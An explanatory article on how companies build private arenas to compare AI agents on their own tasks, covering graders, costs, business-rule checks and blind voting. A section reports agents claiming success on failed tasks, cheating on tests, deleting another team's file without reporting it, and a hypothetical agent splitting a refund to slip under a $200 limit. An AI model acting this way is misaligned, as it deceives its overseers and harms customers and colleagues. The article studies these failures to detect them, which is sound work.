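# Internal evaluation arenas: how companies compare AI agents on their own work, track cost per task and enforce their own rules

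## What an internal evaluation arena is and why companies build one

An internal evaluation arena is a company's private setup for running several AI systems on the same tasks and comparing them on quality, cost, speed and rule-following. The tasks come from the company's own work, such as support tickets, contracts, bug reports and invoices. Companies use the results to decide what to deploy, and to revisit that choice when a new model comes out or a price changes. Ordinary software tests are not enough on their own because an AI system can give different answers to the same request and much office work has no answer key.

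Most of the systems under test are now agents. A model here is a language model, such as Claude or GPT, which takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as databases, email or a payment system. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, context and tools and runs its steps. A company therefore compares candidates, each of which is a combination of model, harness and settings, such as how long the model may reason before it acts. The company picks a candidate for a particular job under particular rules, and the best candidate for one job may be a poor choice for another.

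Buyers tend to focus on the model and overlook the harness. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document company Box, expects harnesses to produce larger differences than the choice among current leading models, and Box now tests the two in combination (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running 14 pairings of model and harness on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, but an 11-point gap between two harnesses is a good reason to test the whole product rather than the model alone.

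### One refund request from start to finish

A hypothetical retailer lets its customer support agent refund up to $200 without approval. Last spring, a customer wrote that her $260 coffee machine had arrived with a cracked water tank, and she asked for her money back. An employee checked the order, got a supervisor's approval and refunded her.

The retailer's engineers turn that old ticket into a test. They strip out the customer's name and card details and load the order into a copy of the company's order, email and payment systems, where no real money moves. They also write down what the agent must do to pass: find the order, ask a supervisor to approve a $260 refund, pay nothing in the meantime and tell the customer what happens next.

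Three candidates then attempt the task. Each attempt is a run, and the engineers repeat the runs because a candidate that succeeds once may fail the next time. Suppose candidate A immediately refunds the full $260 and sends a gracious apology. Candidate B files the approval request and tells the customer that a decision will follow. Candidate C sends two refunds of $130 each.

A grader, which can be a test in code, a person or another model, then scores the results. Simple code can check whether the payment system shows a refund and whether an approval request exists. Code is much worse at judging whether the email was clear and courteous, so a person or a second model judges the email. A grader that saw only the emails might well rank candidate A first, because that customer had her money within a minute.

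Cost and time come from the trace, the stored record of a run, which holds every model call, tool call, result, token count and time. Providers count and bill text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Marshall. A run that reads 30,000 tokens and writes 2,000 would cost 24 cents plus 8 cents, or 32 cents.

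A rule check examines the same trace and records violations separately from the quality score. Candidate A broke the $200 limit. Candidate C is harder to classify because it split the refund into two payments, neither above $200. It complied if the retailer's rule limits each payment, but if the rule limits the total refund on each order, C broke it and hid the breach. Many companies will not have decided which limit they mean until a case like this comes up in testing, and deciding then costs less than deciding after a month of split refunds.

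A gateway and guardrails also matter once the winner goes live. The company's model calls pass through the gateway, a service that can log, price, limit and redirect them. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can block, change or hold back what the agent says or does. A guardrail on the payment tool could have stopped candidate A's refund, whatever reasoning led to it.

### Why the choice keeps coming back

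With a gateway in place, an engineer can switch models by changing one line of code, but getting the application to work as well as before often takes much longer. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those respondents, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% said it was close to a configuration change. Forty-five percent said their company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

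VentureBeat did not ask what the companies had to rework, but interviews suggest it includes prompts, tools and tests that engineers had fitted to one model's behavior. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or pilot use. Some kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken the agent. Further training a model on a company's own examples also ties the agent to that model. PayPal's head of AI product, Ren Zhang, told VentureBeat that PayPal now does less of this training, partly because it has to repeat the work for each new model.

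Before switching models, the retailer can use an arena to check whether this work will be needed, though the arena does not remove the work. The retailer reruns its old tickets with the new model in the old harness and sees which ones now fail.

### What public leaderboards leave open

Public benchmarks and leaderboards that rank models are free to consult and are a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but people who study them know their weaknesses as a basis for the final choice. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, profiled in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and credits them with driving the field's progress.

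The most obvious problem is that benchmark tasks often don't resemble a company's own work. Lu and colleagues point out that benchmark authors usually build tasks from finished work, such as software bugs that someone has already fixed, with a clear goal and a fixed measure of success. Company tasks arrive as loose requests with unstated constraints, and experts judge the results by several standards that change over time. For example, the coffee machine ticket doesn't include the rule about splitting payments. Performance also varies by field. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so a retailer that saw only the overall average would not know which end of that range to expect for its refund desk.

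Model providers can also choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, lets anyone enter a prompt and vote between two anonymous answers, and it turns the votes into ratings. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported an audit of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that a few large providers had tested many private variants and published only the scores they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before it released Llama 4.

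Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even when nobody cheats. Suppose 27 equally good variants each receive a rating with some random error. On average, the highest rating will be about two standard deviations of that error above the variants' true common level. How much this matters depends on the size of the error, which the two sides disagreed about.

Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants, capacity permitting. It estimated the inflation at about 11 rating points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and said a simulated boost of more than 100 points resulted from arbitrary assumptions. Singh and colleagues had also complained that identical models could receive different scores. Arena answered that the scores in question, 1069 and 1054, lay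 within each other's margins of error. That is a fair defence of the ratings as measurements, but it also means that chance can separate identical models by 15 points, and a provider with many entries can pick the highest scorer. Arena's stronger argument is that the inflation disappears as new votes come in after release. Arena also promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel.

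The dispute was partly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of under 9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from models with only downloadable weights (29.7%). The two categories together make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

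Test questions can also leak. Once they circulate, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, so a high score may reflect practice on the test. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the gain proves nothing about its live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 items and is judged by a model instead of human votes. That objection holds for the leaderboard, but the experiment still matters to a company reading a published score on any fixed public test, because it shows that familiarity with the type of question can double a result.

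Private tasks reduce these risks but don't eliminate them. The retailer's tickets still go to the model provider whenever a candidate runs, so their secrecy depends on the contract. Pan and colleagues describe teams that rely on such agreements to keep providers from training on their data. A retailer that tries 27 candidates on a small set of tickets and picks the top scorer also repeats the Llama 4 problem in-house.

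### How many organisations test on their own work

The only available figures on how common internal evaluation arenas are come from surveys of people who chose to answer, and some of the surveyors sell testing tools or services.

*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) surveyed 1,048 people, mostly founders and engineers. About 68% of respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. When asked how they evaluate AI outputs, 27% named their own test sets or similar reference data, and 13% named public benchmarks. The most common answer, at 61%, was manual review, which included "vibe checks", or informal impressions. Eleven percent had no formal process.

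LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a higher figure: 52.4% of respondents said their organisation ran tests on prepared task sets before deployment, while 29.5% said it did no evaluation at all. LangChain, which sells evaluation software, surveyed 1,340 professionals in late 2025, nearly two thirds of them in the technology industry. The gap between 27% and 52.4% is probably due partly to wording and partly to who answers a survey from an evaluation vendor. Neither question covered whether the organisation compares several candidates on the same tasks, which is what makes a set of tests an arena. The nearest figure is Yaron's 26% who handle multiple models by running them and comparing outputs, which could mean anything from a proper trial to an informal side-by-side check.

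Smaller, more detailed studies give lower numbers. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 15 had no curated task set with expected outputs and relied on live experiments, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built one, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies, where 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product. Among larger firms, a study of 101 US quality and technology leaders by the testing firm QualiZeal and the analysts HFS Research found that 57% of enterprises deploy generative AI but just 15% have purpose-built AI testing (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). These results suggest that some private testing is common but that only a minority of organisations that build with AI, perhaps a quarter to a half,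 maintain a set of their own tasks.

AI systems that pass a company's internal tests can still fail its customers. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey of 140 self-selected respondents, 61% of those whose organisations test before deployment had seen this happen within the past year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports that in an earlier wave covering 157 enterprises, the figure was half of all organisations, and only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation.

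Practitioners who accept the need for private tests still disagree about who should grade them and, in live use, how to manage costs and where to enforce business rules. Manual review is the most common grading method in Yaron's survey, but 41% of respondents also use a model as a judge, and supporters of each method have good reasons to distrust the other's scores. Three quarters of respondents adjust their use of AI because of cost, according to Amplify Partners' *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026). Yet the price per token reveals little about the cost of a finished refund, and a spending cap that halts an agent halfway through a task wastes the money already spent. To enforce its $200 limit, the retailer could write it into the agent's instructions, have a second model review each action, or build it into the payment software, where the agent cannot override it.

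## Grading agents with pass-or-fail tests built from the company's own work

Supporters of pass-or-fail tests point out that a company has usually done a job many times before it hands that job to an agent. Its records hold thousands of finished tasks, each with a request and an accepted result, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. Where the requirements for a correct result are clear, ordinary code can check them. The code gives the same verdict on the same result every time, costs almost nothing to rerun when a new model comes out, and is unaffected by how confident the agent sounds. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe a test of this kind that the data company Databricks published in July 2026. They decided against a model grader because, in their experience, it "rewards sounding right over being right".

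### How Databricks turned merged code into tests

Databricks engineers merge thousands of code changes a day, adding each one to the shared codebase after colleagues have reviewed it. A good merged change comes with a description, the reviewers' comments and tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check that it behaves as intended. Gaba and colleagues kept recent changes, so that the tasks would reflect current tools and conventions, and dropped any that bots or AI had written. They also required each change to have good tests and touch only a few parts of the codebase. They then chose changes that covered a range of typical work, from backend services to web pages and build settings.

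They then rewrote each change as a prompt that stated the problem or goal and any constraints but left out the solution. An engineer's description often explains why the fix is right, which leaves an agent little to work out. For example, if an engineer had written "round the tax after the discount, because rounding first overcharges some customers by a cent", the prompt would say only that some discounted orders come out a cent too high.

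Gaba and colleagues next hid the test files from the agent and left it to produce the rest of the change. Databricks's build system can work out which tests depend on the files in the original change. The engineers ran all of those tests, so an agent that fixed the bug but broke a neighbouring feature would fail. Hiding the tests matters because agents may write code that passes a visible test without solving the problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests counts as accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round.

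Scripts and AI helped to generate the tasks, but people checked every one by hand, and the engineers repaired the tests without AI. Some of the original tests were too narrow. One required an exact string of text and so failed some agents for their wording. The engineers rewrote it to check the code's behaviour instead. They also made lax tests stricter and filled gaps in the prompts.

Each candidate ran in its harness's standard setup, with the tools that Databricks engineers normally have. When the agent declared the task complete, the engineers saved its code, put the hidden tests back and ran them. Only those test results determined whether the candidate passed.

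In early experiments, a few scores looked suspiciously high, so the engineers read the traces. They found that the repository, which stores the code and its history, still contained the answers. Every task was built from a merged change, so an agent that could run commands could find the finished version in the history and copy it. The engineers fixed this by disconnecting the agent's working copy from the repository during each run. The retailer could easily make the same mistake by leaving last spring's closing note, "supervisor approved, $260 refunded", in its copy of the coffee machine ticket, where the agent could read it.

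The results fell into three groups. According to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*, the top group passed 82% to 90% of tasks and included Opus 4.8, GLM 5.2 and some configurations of GPT 5.5. The middle group, which included Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4, passed 71% to 82%. GPT 5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 passed 51% to 60%. Gaba and colleagues report 87% for Opus 4.8 and 81% for Sonnet 5, but they put more weight on the groups than on differences of a couple of points. They also found that cost per task varied widely among candidates of similar quality.

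The groups were useful because Databricks also knew from its gateway logs how complex its engineers' requests were. About a quarter of the work they gave to coding agents was of low complexity and about 60% of medium complexity, yet the default models had always been the most expensive. The company decided to send more work to models in the class of Haiku and GPT 5.4-mini. Databricks sells the gateway and other tools for switching between models, so it benefits from this conclusion, though the conclusion would be hard to reach without a test like this one.

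The pass rates apply to self-contained, well-tested changes that a person wrote. The benchmark excludes changes that span many parts of the codebase and changes in areas with few tests, and agents may do worse on both. There will also be fewer suitable tasks as agents write more of the code.

### Checking business records instead of code

Few office tasks come with tests, but many leave a record, such as a refund, a changed address or an invoice marked as paid. A company can run the agent on a copy of its systems and then use code to check the records. The system's logs are a poor substitute because they show only that a request went through. Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* describes an agent that successfully orders a hot latte for someone who asked for an iced one.

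The automation company Zapier has built the most detailed public example of such end-state checks. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) simulate 47 business applications and give agents more than 1,200 tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. They used AI to write the tasks, basing them on the kinds of workflow Zapier's customers set up and on complaints about Zapier's agents. Every task requires the agent to change at least one record. If a task calls for judgment, the agent must record its decision in a form that code can read, for instance by setting a status or sending a case to a particular queue. The grader ignores the agent's reply and the steps it took.

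In one task on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right teams. The simulated company has three customers with similar names and spreadsheets with outdated rows, and its policy on whom to notify is in an email the agent has to find. The grader runs six checks, and the agent must pass all of them. One confirms that the right deal is marked as won, and two confirm that the right teams received an email with the correct customer tier and the deal's value in dollars. The other three confirm that three wrong teams received no notice, since otherwise an agent could pass by emailing everybody.

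An agent that did nothing would pass those last three checks. It would still fail the task, but a score based on the number of checks passed would give it half marks. Version 1.0.6 of the benchmark gives no credit for checks that an idle agent would pass, according to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model whose developers tested it this way.

Very low scores can mean that the tasks are impossible rather than difficult, so test builders have to rule this out. In April 2026 the best model completed only 9.9% of Zapier's tasks. Shepard and Salimans had written a hint sheet for each task, which told the agent which functions to call but not what values to enter. With the hints, even small models scored around 80% to 100%, which suggests that nearly all the tasks were solvable and that the agents' main difficulty was working out which functions to call. By late 2026, on version 1.0.6, the top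 score in each business area ranged from 39% in human resources to 68% in operations. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 tasks using synthetic customer records, checks solvability more directly, by confirming that a reference solution can reach the required state from a fresh copy of the system. Its builders also list prohibited effects beside the intended ones, so that an agent can fail a task for damage done along the way.

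The retailer's refund ticket can work the same way. Suppose the engineers add a script that plays the supervisor and approves the request. When the agent stops, code checks the following:

- Refunds on the coffee machine's order add up to $260.
- An approval request exists for that order and that amount, and the approval has an earlier timestamp than the refund.
- The customer has received a message.
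- Every other record is the same as before the run.

Candidate A, which refunded the customer immediately, fails the second check because it never asked for approval. Candidate C passes the first check because its two payments of $130 add up to the right amount, but it also fails the second. Candidate B passes if it pays the $260 once the approval arrives. An agent that also refunded the coffee grinder in the customer's other order would fail the last check.

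The timestamps show whether the agent asked before or after paying, since the final state of the records can look the same either way. Zapier deliberately ignores the order of steps so that agents can choose their own approach. A company whose rules depend on that order has to check it, using timestamps or the trace.

Testing the $200 limit takes more than one ticket. An agent that sends every request to a supervisor would pass this one but be useless, so the retailer also needs a ticket for, say, $180, which the agent should refund without asking. It needs a third in which the supervisor refuses and the agent should issue no refund.

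### Testing each model call separately

A failed end-state check shows that something went wrong but not where. Asana (2026), which makes software for managing work, therefore tests the parts of its agent as well as the whole. One run of its product AI Teammates can involve up to seven types of model call, each with its own prompt and balance of speed, cost and quality. Asana evaluates models separately for each type. A test sets up a scenario in an isolated environment, calls one component and checks the output. Code checks facts such as whether the agent created the right number of tasks or set the right due date, and a model grader judges whether a status update is accurate and well written.

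For the retailer, the separate calls might be reading the customer's message, finding the order, deciding what to do and writing the reply. Separate tests could show that a cheap model is good enough for finding orders and only the decision needs a better one. Parts that pass separately can still fail together, so Asana also runs the full system several times on harder tasks. AI helps grade these runs, but staff verify every result.

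Asana also tries to fix a new model's mistakes by changing the prompts before it counts those mistakes against the model. Its existing prompts suit the model it already uses, and a new model may fail only because it needs different instructions. Some newer models, for example, did unrequested work until Asana told them to do less. Changing the prompts is fairer to new models, but engineers who keep adjusting them and rerunning the same tests will eventually fit the prompts to those tests. A retailer that copies the practice should set some tickets aside for a final check.

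### When agents report success wrongly or cheat

The best argument for checking records is that agents' own reports are unreliable. Shepard and Salimans found that when leading models failed an AutomationBench task, they usually reported that they had completed it. This happened in 72% of failures by Anthropic's Opus, 91% by Google's Gemini and 84% by OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Typically, an agent given 12 emails to process would handle some of them and then write a summary as if it had finished. Zapier made these tasks hard on purpose, and even the small model Haiku scored 97% on a separate set of simple ones, so the retailer should see fewer failures on routine refunds. But the percentages are shares of failed tasks, so when a refund does fail, the agent may still tell the customer that it is on its way, and she will not know about the failure.

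Rippling, a payroll and personnel software company, found a similar case in tests on its own records. It ran 15 models and counted an attempt as a success only if the agent finished and the result passed the correctness checks the company uses in production. It later repeated the tests with another model, Grok 4.6. According to SaaStr's *Rippling Tested 15 AI Models on Real Payroll Data*, Grok 4.6 completed only 54% of the required fields but reported completing 100%, so a grader that relied on the agent's report would have passed it.

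Agents can also pass a test by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios and covering 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are too imprecise to rank the best models (the range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

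In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A test that measured only free space would have passed the agent, but a check that nothing else had changed would have caught the deletion.

Cheating can greatly inflate a pass rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and audited 1,518 traces. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but models solved only 26.1% of tasks without cheating. Instructions not to cheat helped, and the strictest version cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is not much use. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity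 tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

Removing the opportunity to cheat is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model obeying instructions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of the original rate, without lowering task success. Databricks also removed an opportunity to cheat when it cut off the repository's history. Candidates in an arena should also have no access to each other's work. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat went on to cheat themselves, and 34% cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject one.

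Tests in code are not always the best way to detect cheating, though. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents easy chances to cheat and compared several ways of catching them. A model grader was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. This suggests that a person or a model should also read the traces, which is how Databricks discovered its leak. It doesn't show that a model should decide whether the code works, which Databricks objected to.

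### What pass-or-fail tests miss

Good tests take skilled work. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition, for which more than 20 experienced open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, 50 tasks would take over 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. Databricks had a much easier start because its engineers had already written the tests for other reasons, but it still had to review every task by hand. A check on a refund is far simpler than either, but the retailer must first build working copies of its order, email and payment systems, then update them whenever the real ones change. A small company may reasonably decide to spend the week reading 30 transcripts instead of building tests.

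Tests can also fail good work, as the exact-string test at Databricks did. Zapier's checks rely on exact matches too, and Shepard and Salimans list paraphrasing among the agents' common faults. Marking an agent down for paraphrasing is fair when the instructions demand a precise value, such as a meeting's ID number, but it would be unfair to fail the retailer's agent for writing "my manager will look at this" when the test requires the word "supervisor". Faulty tests can shift results noticeably. A post listed on the link-sharing site backlist reports that when the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark, fixed 31% of its tasks, every model's score rose by 6 to 12 points.

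Tests can also pass bad work. Code can satisfy every test and still be so untidy, or make so many unwanted changes, that an experienced developer would refuse to merge it. Cognition therefore combines tests with rubrics, written lists of criteria for judging quality. It reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used public benchmark. But rubrics require the subjective judgment that pass-or-fail tests avoid, and Cognition needed several stages of review to keep that judgment consistent.

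The most serious limit is that much office work has no end state that code can check. Zapier's solution of making the agent record its decision works well when the agent must choose between refunding a customer and asking a supervisor. It helps much less with a test in which Asana's agent reads every product team's plans and works out what support each will need from one platform team. This took Asana's technical lead a full day by hand, and code cannot check the quality of the agent's analysis. The refund ticket has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the third check would pass a message that was rude, confusing or wrong about when the money will arrive.

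## Letting the people who do the work vote blind

A supervisor on the retailer's refund desk can usually tell which of two replies to the same customer she would rather send, even if she could not have listed beforehand everything a good reply needs. Blind voting relies on that ability. The company shows two answers to someone who knows the job, hides which system wrote which, and asks for the better one. Nobody has to define success first, so voters can reward a quality that no test writer thought of. Any experienced employee can also take part, whereas few know how to build a good test. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025), from Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, gives both reasons for asking lawyers to vote.

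People are also more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or reject both answers. For the same pair, the share of votes rejecting both rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, among returning voters as well as new ones. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. If the retailer's staff marked replies out of ten, a model tested in autumn could score lower than one tested in spring only because the staff had become harder to please.

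### How votes become a rating

The votes in that study came from Chatbot Arena, the public site that made the method popular and whose leaderboard later drew complaints about selective reporting. LMSYS, the research group that built it, reported in a post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that the site collected 4,700 votes in its first week. Visitors see two anonymous answers side by side, can keep chatting before they vote, and learn the models' names only afterwards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked for comparisons rather than scores because so many different people would not apply one scale consistently. They also filtered out conversations that named a model or its maker, since those votes were not blind. A company that copies the method should also put the two answers in random order, in case voters favour whichever they read first.

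Chiang and colleagues turn the votes into a ranking with the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system a strength, s, and assumes the chance of a voter preferring A to B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). A system with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three out of four votes. Software finds the strengths that would have made the actual votes most likely. Two systems that were never compared directly can still be ranked through the opponents they share.

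Most arenas show these strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If s = 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, the same formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

An agent's expected win rate is 50% against an opponent with the same rating, 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change these percentages.

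Chess federations update ratings after each game. The new rating is the old one plus K × (result − predicted result), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K at 32, beating an equal opponent earns 16 points. Chatbot Arena first used this method, but the final ratings depend on K and the order of the votes. This makes much more sense for a chess player who improves than for a model that stays the same throughout a test. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all votes at once and reported much more stable ratings. Many people still call the results Elo scores.

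### Harvey's monthly vote by lawyers

Harvey's internal arena, BigLaw Bench: Arena, is the most fully described company version of this method. Every month, Harvey compares its major systems with general-purpose models, internal prototypes and sometimes human lawyers. A round usually has five to ten competitors and hundreds of legal tasks from Harvey's own lawyers and its clients. Harvey pairs each competitor's answer with every other competitor's answer to the same task. Three to ten lawyers review each pair, choose one answer or declare no preference, and write down why. A sample comment quoted by de la Roche refers only to "Response A" and "Response B", which suggests that the lawyers do not see the systems' names.

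The number of votes needed grows quickly as systems are added. Five systems make ten pairs, so if five lawyers each compare every pair on 100 tasks, they cast 10 × 100 × 5 = 5,000 votes. Ten systems make 45 pairs and would need 22,500 votes. Harvey's lawyers cast tens of thousands of votes a month.

De la Roche published the results of a September 2025 round with four systems, which received ratings of 1500 (D), 1469 (C), 1467 (A) and 1294 (B). The table below compares the actual votes with what the formula predicts from those ratings.

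| Pair | Votes for the first system | Predicted from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| D against C | 57.39% | 54.45% |
| D against A | 54.01% | 54.73% |
| D against B | 73.87% | 76.60% |
| C against A | 57.29% | 50.29% |
| C against B | 70.27% | 73.25% |
| A against B | 79.27% | 73.02% |

For D against C, the 31-point difference gives a predicted win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−31/400)), or 54.45%, about three percentage points below the actual vote. The prediction for C against A is less accurate. Their ratings are almost equal, and de la Roche concludes that the results can't show which one lawyers would prefer, but lawyers comparing them side by side chose C 57% of the time. The ratings are close because A beat the weak system B by a wider margin than C did. If Harvey had already ruled out B and wanted to choose between A and C, the direct votes would be the better guide. A company should therefore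 look at the table of pairs as well as the ranking.

Harvey's researchers then sort the written reasons into four categories, called preference drivers: alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence. They label each comment with its strongest driver and any others. For example, a comment that praised an answer mainly for its clear citations but also for its bold headings would be labeled trust first and presentation second. The researchers count how often each system wins or loses for each reason, so Harvey can see what to fix, which a rating alone wouldn't show. "Deep research" models, which produce long and detailed reports, often lost the overall vote but scored well on intelligence.

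In late 2025, lawyers preferred a new version of Harvey's assistant, built mainly on GPT-5, over Claude 4.5 in 70% of votes, which helped persuade Harvey to release it. Newer models have since replaced both. Harvey chose the tasks and the voters and had a product to sell, so its published wins over general-purpose models are weaker evidence than its comparisons between its own prototypes.

A rating only compares the systems in the test, so the winner may still be poor. Harvey partly solves this by including human answers in the comparison. Its *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* (2026) describes a test of questions about EDGAR, the US database of company filings. Voters preferred answers by human lawyers to those from Harvey's system about 70% of the time, and the general-purpose systems did no better. After Harvey rebuilt its system, voters were split almost evenly between its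 answers and the lawyers'. The retailer could also enter the replies its own staff sent last spring.

### Running a private arena in Open WebUI

A smaller organisation can collect votes without building anything. Open WebUI is software for running a private chat page on a company's own systems, and Open WebUI's *Evaluation* describes its built-in Arena Model feature. An administrator switches on the feature, which is off by default, and lists the models to compare. Employees then select the arena model and chat as usual, while the software picks a model at random for each message. They rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and an administrator-only leaderboard ranks the models by Elo rating.

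A thumbs up affects the leaderboard only if the same request has another answer, called a sibling message. The employee gets one by regenerating the reply or running several models side by side. If there are four answers and the employee gives the first a thumbs up, that answer gets a win over each of the other three, whether or not the employee read them. A thumbs down counts as a loss to each of the others, so an even worse answer can gain a win. Staff therefore need to read all the answers before rating any of them.

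Both answers may also come from the same model. Such a rating leaves the model's score unchanged but adds one win and one loss to its record. With only two models in the pool, this would happen about half the time. Employees can avoid it by choosing two named models to compare side by side, but then the vote is no longer blind.

The retailer could tag chats by topic and see separate rankings for refunds and delivery questions. It could also record which two models met and which one won, then feed those records to Arena-Rank, a free package from LMArena that fits Bradley-Terry ratings to any set of results. Liip, a web agency, built its own blind arena for comparing chatbot configurations, with ratings of good, neutral or bad. It uses the arena before major changes and found the results more useful than spreadsheets of automated scores.

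### What sways voters

Voters often reward an answer for its length and appearance. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measured this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model. For each vote, they divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, and did the same for headings, bold text and lists. The model estimates how much each feature affects the vote and adjusts the ratings to account for it. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the features.

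The adjustment can go too far, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as explaining its reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and planned experiments to separate such cases from bias. Some of what looks like bias also matters to the retailer, because customers want replies that are easy to read.

Voters who overlook errors are harder to excuse. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji), annotators comparing deliberately flawed answers rated factually wrong ones above ones that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency among people judging AI analyses of their own data. Across 2,038 votes, reports with more figures and tables won more often, even after adjusting for the model and for other features such as word count. In a subset of 37 pairs, one report had better charts and the other was more correct,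 and users chose the more correct one only 15 times. Three AI judges had decided which report was more correct, so the result depends on their accuracy, but it should still worry a company that plans to let votes alone decide.

Hiding the names may not keep the vote blind either. Employees who use one assistant every day may recognise its phrasing or its frequent bullet points. They can also recognise a fast model by its speed. Scale AI, which collects votes inside a chat application, adjusts its ratings for loading time as well as length and formatting (*SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025). The retailer could wait until both replies are ready before showing them, put them in the same plain format, and keep the engineers who built a candidate from voting on it.

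### When experts disagree or cast too few votes

Experts shown the same two answers often choose differently. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared finished documents without knowing who or what had produced them, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. In *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians judged the same 18 pairs of medical answers. Two physicians agreed 59.6% of the time, and all six agreed on only four pairs. Agreement can be higher on short, familiar material. In *Howzat?* (2024), educators compared hints for beginner programmers and agreed more than the researchers had expected from earlier studies.

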